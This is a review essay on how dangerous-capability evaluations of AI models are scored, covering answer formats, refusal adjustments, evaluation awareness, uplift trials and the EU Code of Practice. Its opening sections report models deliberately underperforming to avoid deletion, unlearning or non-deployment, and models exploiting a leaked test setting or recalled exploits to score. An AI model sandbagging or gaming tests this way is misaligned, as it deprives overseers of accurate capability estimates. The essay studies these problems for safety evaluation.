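Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the evidence as mixed. In one study, stating that a prompt was a test had little effect on how open reasoning models behaved. In another, such statements made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, a test of how models handle harmful requests. The review also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. This fits with *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release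 by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which detected no cases where GPT-5.2's reasoning on capability tests included a statement that its alignment was being evaluated.

The lack of such statements is only weakly reassuring. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the think tank IAPS, reports that in UK AISI's work, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions.

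Awareness of being tested could also raise a capability score. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B complied with requests on FORTRESS 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that the task was testing its ability than when it reasoned that the task was testing its safety. Inserting statements about the test's purpose into the model's reasoning shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. A model may therefore refuse a multiple-choice virology question less often if it looks like a biology exam than if it seems to come from a real user. Testers could then measure the model's knowledge more accurately, but they would underestimate how often it refuses real users.

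The clearest cases of models scoring lower involve a stated consequence for scoring high. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, has used a ten-question multiple-choice quiz in which the model learns that a high score will trigger unlearning. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a similar experiment in which a model with the goal of advancing mathematics learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without this information and mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning. O'Brien reports that OpenAI's o3 worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test, then deliberately failed it after reading that high-scoring models would be deleted. Nobody had told o3 to protect itself. O'Brien describes a single case and does not say how often this happened. *where we are on evaluation awareness*,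 a 2026 LessWrong post, reports that Meta's Muse Spark also deliberately underperformed in Apollo Research's tests to preserve its deployment.

In all of these cases, the model had a reason to score low besides the format of the test. The same is true in *Propensities Please* (2026), which labelled harmless questions as part of a fictional dangerous-capability test. The system prompt told the model that a high score would lead to changes that stopped it helping users, and that it should secretly underperform. The researchers analysed only questions the model had answered correctly without the label. This makes any fall in the score easier to see, but it also counts ordinary variation as a fall, because a score that starts at 100% can only go down. Repeating the unlabelled questions would show how much of the drop comes from ordinary variation.

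In *probing and steering evaluation awareness*, Nguyen adjusted internal features related to evaluation in a model that was sandbagging on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and the model's score partly recovered. This suggests that such features can affect the score of a model that is already underperforming, but not that they make an ordinary model underperform.

Most of the sandbagging experiments used harmless questions, and most explicitly told the model to do badly or trained it to. They show that models can lower their scores and sometimes leave traces in their choice of letters, but not how often a released model does this on a real dangerous-capability test. None has shown that the multiple-choice format alone lowers a capability score by making a model aware that it is being tested. Comparing scores with and without options can't settle whether it does, because removing the options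 also removes lucky guesses and clues. A better experiment would keep the options and change only the context, for example by presenting the same question once as an exam item and once as part of a technician's checklist, with no mention of what happens after a high score.

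## What developers' and outside testers' reports show

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, or 90% if refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI's level of concern is 80%, so whether the model exceeds it depends on how refusals are scored. The card covers dangerous-capability tests of a released model, while most of the experiments described so far used harmless questions, small models or both.

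### Tests and formats in recent reports

OpenAI ran eight current biology tests on Astra. Four consist of questions and inform its decision about the High threshold. One of these is single-choice, one is multiple-response and two require short open answers. In the other four, which inform the decision about the Critical threshold, the model gets biological data, such as measurements for about half the variants of a protein, and has to predict further results. The cyber tests are all agent tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) again reports separate tests for the two biology thresholds.

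OpenAI is also trying formats without a conventional answer key. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results.

Anthropic releases its strongest models in two forms. Fable has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is the same model for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes this arrangement for the latest pair. For the previous pair, 5.1, Anthropic names four cyber tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses. According to MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's risk decision on Mythos 5.1, the company combined automated biology tests with tests run by people. In one of the automated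 tests, the model has to design RNA sequences.

Outside testers use a wider mix of tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers five sets of questions, two agent tasks, a refusal test and open-ended probing by virologists.

| Model and tester | Subject | Answer format | Elicitation and refusals | Checks on answer options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Biology, High threshold | Single choice, multiple response, short answers | Model can refuse; scores with and without adjustment | None reported |
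| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Biology, Critical threshold | Predictions from data | Software tools in some tests; helpful-only version also tested | No options |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | Cyber | Agent tasks | Repeated attempts; up to 64 subagents in expert-supervised tests | No options |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio | Biology | Multiple response and other questions; agent tasks | Filters off; helpful-only version also tested; refusals left out of question scores | Compared with a more shortcut-resistant version |
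| Mythos 5.1, Anthropic | Cyber | Agent tasks | Version for approved users | No options |
| Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR's account | Biology | Tests run by people; automated tests | Version for approved users | No options in the RNA task |

OpenAI doesn't report scores with reordered options or a choices-only score for either of its two tests with answer options. The missing scores for reordered options probably matter little. If a new order switched 5% of answers between right and wrong, a score on the 60-question multiple-choice test would typically move by about 3 points, and Astra's two scores are 17 points below and 10 points above the level of concern. The missing choices-only score matters more, because only OpenAI and its partners can look for clues in a private test.

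Tests with the same name can use different formats, as Google's earlier reporting shows. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a single-choice version of SecureBio's virology questions, while the standard version is multiple-response. Blind guessing scores much higher on the single-choice version, so the two scores are not comparable. Google's report met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any one test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

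xAI had published even less at that point. In June 2025, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk at all.

### Four biology tests of GPT-6 Astra

The next table gives Astra's scores on the four tests for the High threshold. The threshold for each test is based on human experts' performance. For the multiple-choice test, OpenAI says the adjusted score counts refusals, and cautious replies that don't fully answer the question, as correct.

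| Test | Format | Threshold | Score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple response, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short answer, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Four options, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

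On the four-option test, the figures correspond to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones, and 16 refusals or partial replies. Astra would have reached the threshold by getting 10 of those 16 right. Blind guessing would have added only 4 correct answers, for a score of 70%. If Astra had done as well on those 16 as on the questions it answered, it would have scored 86%. OpenAI's adjusted score is therefore the highest Astra could have achieved, and testing a helpful-only version would show where in the range its real ability lies.

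SecureBio instead adjusts by leaving refusals out. If OpenAI uses the same adjustment on all four tests, Astra would score about 60% on the virology questions under SecureBio's rule, compared with 63% under OpenAI's. SecureBio's own result for a pre-release version was 57.8%. All these figures are far above the experts' 31%, so the choice of rule makes no practical difference here, but "refusal-adjusted" and "refusal-corrected" scores from different reports are not interchangeable.

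Changes in scores between models are even harder to interpret. OpenAI attributes very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to its safety training rather than to changes in what the models can do.

Answer format doesn't explain which thresholds Astra crossed, because Astra scored 13 points below the threshold on one short-answer test and 12 points above it on the other. Some of this difference may come from the human comparison. TroubleshootingBench's threshold is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends heavily on how well two or three people did.

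### ProtocolQA with and without answer options

ProtocolQA's questions are about faulty versions of published laboratory procedures. OpenAI changed them from multiple choice to short answer to make the test harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with doctorates answered the new version, and OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 54%, as the threshold.

OpenAI reports only Astra's open-ended score, so the effect of the conversion cannot be measured directly. Older models allow a rough comparison. ProtocolQA belongs to LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice collection that Ho and Berg considered largely saturated by June 2025, meaning that leading models scored too high for it to separate them. Fifteen months later, Astra, a much stronger model, scored 41% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

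Guessing explains some of this. A model that knows 41% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest would score about 56%. A nearly perfect score would mean that the model also used clues or eliminated wrong options, or that good answers were marked wrong in the open version.

The marking may have lowered Astra's score on ProtocolQA. Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online, than on ProtocolQA, whose well-known procedures it should know better. A failed experiment often has several possible fixes, and a grader with one reference answer may reject the others. The scientists presumably lost points this way too, since even their 80th percentile was only 54%, but a model could lose more if it tends to suggest different fixes from theirs. The questions in the two tests also differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

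OpenAI could check this with little effort by giving Astra the original multiple-choice questions and asking experts to judge the rejected open answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. If most of those answers would work in a laboratory, the model is better at troubleshooting than its score suggests. If they wouldn't, the original answer options made the questions much easier.

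Ho and Berg have a more basic objection to ProtocolQA, which applies even when the answer options are removed. An attacker can look up the correct published procedure, so it is unclear what ability the planted errors measure.

### Multiple-response scores and open answers

The best evidence on clues in current tests comes from SecureBio. Its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) now has a second version, VCT-v2, which is more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the first version and 57.7% on the second, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. By comparison, removing the shortcut questions from WMDP's biology test lowered the scores of several ordinary models by 8 to 10 points.

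The simplest explanation is that these models gain little from clues in the original VCT. That would make sense for a multiple-response test, where a clue that reveals whether one statement is correct still leaves the model to judge all the others. But changing the version can also make questions easier, which might have offset the loss of clues.

SecureBio's results also suggest that leaving refused questions out of the score works reasonably well on this test. Four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards scored between about 59% and 62%. If the refused questions had been much harder or easier than the others, the scores of variants that refused different numbers of questions should have differed more.

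Refusals can still reduce a raw score to zero. With the filters off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests in an agent task on evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. A tester who counted refusals as failures would have seen the score fall to zero within weeks, although a version without biological safeguards still scored 69.8%.

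The choice of test also affects which model looks more capable in biology. GPT-6 Astra had the highest VCT score SecureBio had seen at the time, but it scored 61.6% on World-Class Biology, which has open-ended questions, compared with 67.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored about 3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT but lower on World-Class Biology. The tests cover different subjects, so format may not be the cause, and the 6-point gap on World-Class Biology is only about six of its roughly 100 questions. Still, a developer that reported only one of the tests could show either steady progress or steady decline, depending on which it chose.

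Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads GPT-6.2's results on OpenAI's High-threshold biology tests as a slight fall from GPT-6 Astra, and worries about sandbagging and evaluation awareness. The worry has some basis, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when told to. But OpenAI also adjusted GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which could lower raw scores by itself. SecureBio's higher VCT score, which excludes refusals, fits the change in refusals somewhat better than it fits sandbagging.

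### Scoring problems in tests without options

The way testers set up and score agent tasks can change the result as much as reordering the options does in a multiple-choice test. OpenAI found an example in a biology test that it has since retired. The model received five candidate proteins and had to identify which ones bind to a target, without being told that exactly one did. Some interim versions of the model discovered this from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included the phrase "single_true".

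If an answer must name exactly the right set of proteins from five candidates, a random guesser has about a 3% chance of being correct. A guesser who knows that only one protein binds has a 20% chance. The leak could therefore have brought a model most of the way to the old 30% threshold without any knowledge of proteins. The released model and a helpful-only version both scored 0%, but these scores don't prove that either model lacked the knowledge, because a model that always names two candidates scores 0% however much it knows.

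Models can also use memorised answers in cyber tests. ExploitBench gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets in exploiting it. Astra got the full score, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI thinks this kind of recall may have inflated the score. It also built a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version, so recall can't explain its whole lead.

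A faulty grader can also lower scores. In SEC-bench Pro, models try to find flaws in the software that runs web pages. OpenAI concluded that the public grading program could not reliably trace a flaw to its source, which limited how high models could score. OpenAI now has another agent audit each solution.

The outside security company Irregular reports that Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The first figure is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve over repeated attempts, and the second to what a single attempt would achieve. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular also reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The exact percentage hardly matters for such results, since a working attack on real software shows the capability directly.

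### Epoch AI's review of biorisk tests

Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed what eight developers had published about their biology tests by June 2025. Automatically marked, closed-ended questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sources were the VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP. Ho and Berg considered the VCT by far the most informative because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, whereas many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz.

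They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule the danger out either. They considered a low score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous.

Astra's results weaken the first half of that rule. Its raw score on the tacit-knowledge test was 63%, below the threshold of 80%, but 16 of the 22 answers it missed were refusals or partial replies. The rule should apply only if the model tried to answer, in a format that lets it show what it knows, a condition that Ho and Berg didn't spell out.

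Newer reports have made several of their other findings out of date. In 2025, the VCT was the only one of the three common tests that models had not saturated. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 61%, which leaves room for improvement but is nearly three times the experts' average of about 22%. Comparing models with experts on this test therefore no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-threshold tests for similar reasons.

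Ho and Berg also noted that outside testers often lacked access to the newest models before release, and that results for one developer's model on another developer's tests were rare. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra, including a version without biological safeguards, 22 days before its release, and it plots scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the same virology test. But SecureBio is a specialist that OpenAI chose to work with, and other researchers still can't repeat the most informative runs.

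Their complaint about missing detail is less outdated. They pointed out that Anthropic, in a trial for Opus 4, had set the level of concern at five times a baseline of 25%, which would be 125%, without saying whether scores could exceed 100%. OpenAI's report on Astra is clearer about thresholds, question counts and refusals. The critics' strongest objection also still holds, because no written question can measure whether someone has the physical skill to carry out an experiment.

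### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Testers can correct a score for refusals only if they know which replies were refusals. They lost that knowledge for some tasks when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In its system card, Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model in two configurations, with Fable's safeguards blocking work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, which affects under 5% of sessions. Testers who can see the switch can exclude those replies, but if they overlook it, they are partly testing Opus 4.8.

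According to the system card, Anthropic directly reduced Fable's ability to handle requests about developing frontier language models, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal signals. Fable did not pass these requests to another model or tell the user that a limit applied. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

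Outside evaluators objected that they could no longer tell whether the model had failed a task or Anthropic had blocked it. The limits affect a small share of traffic, but evaluators who test whether a model can do AI research send exactly the requests that trigger them.

Hidden limits make a score much more uncertain than ordinary refusals do. Suppose a model succeeds at 40 tasks out of 100 and visibly refuses 20. Without refusals, it would have succeeded at between 40 and 60. If the limits are hidden, any of the 60 failures could be due to them, and the true figure could be between 40 and 100. Asking again or reading the transcripts may not help, since a weakened answer looks like a failure from lack of ability. It also looks like sandbagging, so a tester might accuse the model of deliberately underperforming when its developer had limited it.

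Anthropic had an understandable reason to hide the limits, because a determined user can learn from a visible block what to work around. The scores still measure how much help an ordinary Fable user gets, but they can't show that the underlying model lacks a capability. To show that, evaluators need either a version without the hidden limits or a record from Anthropic of which replies the limits affected.

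Anthropic later revised Fable's safeguards. According to a change-log entry in the system card, certain concerns about the model's welfare apply to a "prior version of these safeguards". The limits in this case concerned AI research, not biology or cyber attacks. A developer that used the same method in those fields would create the same problem, and a falsely reassuring score there could do more harm.

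### Where format could still change a decision

For OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models, answer format no longer determines whether the first set of strong biology safeguards applies. OpenAI adopted its High safeguards for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 without definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. It kept them for GPT-6 Astra, even though that model scored below the threshold on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Because the safeguards are already in place, better scoring of the biology tests could at most justify removing them.

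OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise rates the smaller, cheaper Terra and Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity, along with the flagship, Sol. Format matters more if a developer tests a small model separately and releases it with weaker safeguards because it scored low. Small models also tend to be more sensitive to option order, as gpt-6-luna was in Ok and colleagues' experiment.

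A score that counts refusals as wrong answers, like Beam's on the VCT, can understate what an attacker would get. This is clearest for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

OpenAI also relied on low scores to conclude that Astra had not reached the next level up, Critical, in biology. Astra scored below the threshold on all four prediction tests. It was far below on three of them, but on the fourth, which involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will package, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Better tools or more attempts could plausibly close that gap. OpenAI also calls the thresholds for the three new tests preliminary, having set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

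The choice of measure can matter as much in these tests as the choice between open and multiple-choice questions does in others. The test on virus shells scores only the order in which the model ranks the variants. Another test, on how a virus that infects bacteria evolves, uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mutations that actually appear. Suppose two models both rank the right mutation first out of a thousand, but one gives it a probability of 50% and the other 1%. A ranking measure gives both the same score, while the logarithmic measure gives the first 0.7 and the second 4.6, where lower is better. A model could therefore miss the threshold because it is poorly calibrated, even if its ranking would be useful to a biologist.

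OpenAI tests capabilities at the highest reasoning setting to get what it calls an upper bound, but the bound holds only for the prompts, tools and attempts it used. Anthropic faces the same difficulty with its next threshold, which covers novel biological and chemical weapons. It revised that threshold in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A month later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold, but it was not certain.

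## Trials with people as a check on test scores

A written test measures how well a model answers questions that experts wrote, but an attacker would have to think of the questions, judge the answers and then do the work. Uplift trials come closest to an outside check on whether a high score overstates the danger, because they measure what people achieve. Researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with or without a model, then compare the results. The group without the model usually still has the internet, since an attacker would have it too.

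Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also having the model do the task alone. They define two ratios:

uplift = result of people with the model / result of people without it

synergy = result of people with the model / the better result of people alone and the model alone

If people succeed 10% of the time without the model and 30% with it, and the model alone succeeds 40% of the time, the uplift is 3 and the synergy is 0.75. The model triples these people's success rate, but they still succeed less often than the model does alone.

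### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 77 participants in one group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the 76 in the other had only the internet. Neither group received a procedure, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

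Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The uplift ratio is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with models completed the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated an uplift of 1.4 on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

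These results are much less impressive than the models' scores on written tests. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on tests including ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which tests AI models and whose staff helped run the trial. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants would complete the core tasks with models and 12% without them. Both predictions were too high, so the experts and forecasters had misjudged the difficulty of the laboratory work as well as the help from the models.

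With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only 36% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a non-significant result isn't evidence of safety unless the data rule out an effect of a size chosen beforehand. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of a worrying effect. This trial makes an uplift that large unlikely but doesn't rule out a doubling. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

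### Bad advice and unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that the models had enough knowledge but the novices lacked the manual skill to use the advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by reviewing the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of participants who had used models. Before assembling DNA, they had to pick the right pieces from a set of 17 and choose a suitable method. This step needs no manual skill, so the models should have been especially useful.

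The original analysis counted 56 of 60 people as having requested the right pieces. But many of them had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Testers face the same scoring problem when a model hedges in an open answer. Only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

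Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, particularly when the prompts were poor. Poor manual skill therefore explains less of the original result than it first seemed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat with newer models might find more uplift. The finding also suggests an easy way to improve written tests. Experts write most of the questions and include the details that matter, so testers could add questions worded by novices who don't know which details to include.

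### Novices taking the written tests

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied novices working on a computer, with models of about the same generation as Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with programming experience did longer computer tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition.

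Overall, models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The study's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87); the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' average of 22.2%.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and infers that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The difference is smaller when both results are expressed as ratios of success rates, which are 3.4 for digital analysis and 1.4 for cell culture. Part of the remaining difference arises because 55% of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio would have been only about 1.8 even if everyone using a model had succeeded.

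Zhang and colleagues measured success with written tests, which is a more basic problem. If clues in the answer options raise a model's score, they also raise the score of a person who copies its answers. The study is good evidence that novices can get useful answers from a model, but it can't show whether those answers would help them in a laboratory.

### The elicitation gap on the user's side

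On some tests, novices with models scored well below what a model achieved without them.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

The shortfall is an elicitation gap on the user's side. Users can prompt a model as poorly as testers can, and they can also reject a correct answer. Let m be the share of questions the model answers correctly, a the share of its correct answers that the user keeps, and c the share of its wrong answers that the user corrects:

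user's score = m × a + (1 − m) × c

On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model scored 49% and novices using AI models scored 25%. If the novices never corrected a model's wrong answer, they kept only about half of the correct ones. They probably kept a larger share of the correct answers they actually received, because they didn't always use the best model or ask it the full question.

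Most participants (83%) tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who can't recognise a correct answer may do better by accepting the best model's answer, even though checking is usually sensible. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although images can help diagnose a failed experiment. But people who used the models more did no better in cell culture, so using them more would not necessarily have closed the gap.

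The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam is hard to interpret. A few participants found questions from that test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Participants could also search the web and spend far longer on a question than the models did.

A developer can't assume users will stay this ineffective. People may learn to use a model better, or someone may build a program that runs it with little human input. Either would close part of the gap without any change to the model.

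### Planning trials with stronger models

In April 2026, Anthropic reported both written scores and a trial with people for Claude Mythos Preview. Twelve biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to use a helpful-only version of the model to write a procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would guarantee failure. The procedures contained 4.3 of them on average, and the best contained two. Procedures from ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The biologists with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than a group with only internet access, though that group had just six people.

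The result did not come close to Anthropic's level of concern, which was an average below 1.8 fatal errors. But the same model exceeded the level of concern on the written virology test, where it scored 57.4%, and on two long computer tasks. These levels aren't equally demanding, because one requires average expert performance on separate questions and another requires a nearly flawless procedure.

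The difference matters because errors accumulate over a long procedure, so a score that would be impressive on separate questions can correspond to a procedure that almost always fails. The biologists made 4.3 fatal errors out of 18, which means they got 76% of the critical points right. If errors are independent, their chance of getting all 18 right is 0.76 to the 18th power, or 0.7%. Even at Anthropic's level of concern, the chance would be only 15%. The real chances could be higher, because a skilled worker might notice a mistake and fix it.

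In five runs without a person, the model averaged 4.0 fatal errors, about the same as the biologists who used it, so the users don't explain this shortfall. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios. Graders found that it sometimes elaborated on unworkable ideas without questioning them, a weakness that tests with only well-posed questions can't reveal.

Other planning trials have found larger effects. In a UK AI Security Institute study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. As in the Mythos Preview trial, participants did not have to carry out the procedure.

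Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a much larger trial of an unreleased Amazon model. The trial collected 527 usable plans or pairs of plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from people with at most modest relevant training. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. They rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better for 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, but neither field met the trial's standard for material uplift. Only the radiological field met it, and Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test before wider deployment.

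Expert-level instructions didn't reliably lead to much better plans, but the trial had a strict standard for what counted as an improvement. The gain had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and equal at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people started with the model and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and that missing a dangerous effect does more harm than a false alarm. The trial's negative results are therefore weaker evidence than its positive one.

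The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small planning trial that Reflection ran before releasing Beam. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model, so it measured what Beam adds beyond a model that attackers can already download, not its full uplift compared with using the internet alone. The result was not statistically significant.

### How the trials differ from an attack

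In these trials, researchers use harmless stand-ins or stop at a written plan. Active Site's participants worked with a harmless virus in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. They did not have to obtain materials in secret or combine the tasks into one project. In these respects, their work was easier than an attacker's would be.

In other respects, the participants were at a disadvantage compared with an attacker. They worked four hours a day, could not study the tasks at home, and had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker could keep going for a year and would probably be more determined than a student paid by the hour. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR, and the results appeared six months after it ended. The trial may therefore be weak evidence of what someone could do with the models available by then.

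Researchers also disagree about how much laboratory inexperience protects against misuse. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, states that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results partly support both views, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells but almost nobody completed the whole sequence.

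### Whether written tests overstate the danger

Very few of the novices in Active Site's trial could do experts' work, even with help from mid-2025 models that had outscored experts on written tests. For those models, a score above the experts' was therefore not a sign that novices could do the work. However, the trial doesn't show that the scores overstated what the models knew. Bad advice from the models could explain the low completion rate, but so could users' poor questions or lack of manual skill, which are not faults in the model.

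The trials also can't say how much of any overestimate comes from answer format. None of them tested whether a model's single-choice, multiple-response or open-ended score is the best predictor of what people achieve with it. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to find out, which is to fit a regression that predicts uplift from several test scores:

uplift ≈ β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + … + βₙ × scoreₙ

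If the scores came from the same questions in different formats, the weights β would show which format is most informative. Estimating these weights would take many more trials than exist, all with similar tasks and participants, because a trial that lets people switch between models, as Active Site's did, gives only one value of uplift. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million.

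A trial that finds little uplift also can't support an inability claim about a stronger model released later. Because Active Site chose models with high scores, its trial can't show whether a model with a low score would help people more than its score suggests.

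## What safety frameworks require and which checks they should add

Trials with people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model, so developers will keep basing most release decisions on tests that software can score. EU rules, developers' own frameworks and voluntary guidance all address such tests, but they cover elicitation in far more detail than answer options.

### The EU Code of Practice

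The strictest rules are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers of the most advanced models can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has had the power to request information, access models and recall them since 2 August 2026.

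Signatories must run tests that have internal validity (the result doesn't come from faults in the test), external validity (it carries over to real use) and reproducibility. Their elicitation must be at least state of the art and minimise the risk of under-elicitation and model deception, such as sandbagging. It must also match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools the model will have in normal use. Larger compute budgets, better prompts and fine-tuning are examples of suitable methods, so no single one is compulsory. Test teams need enough staff to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores.

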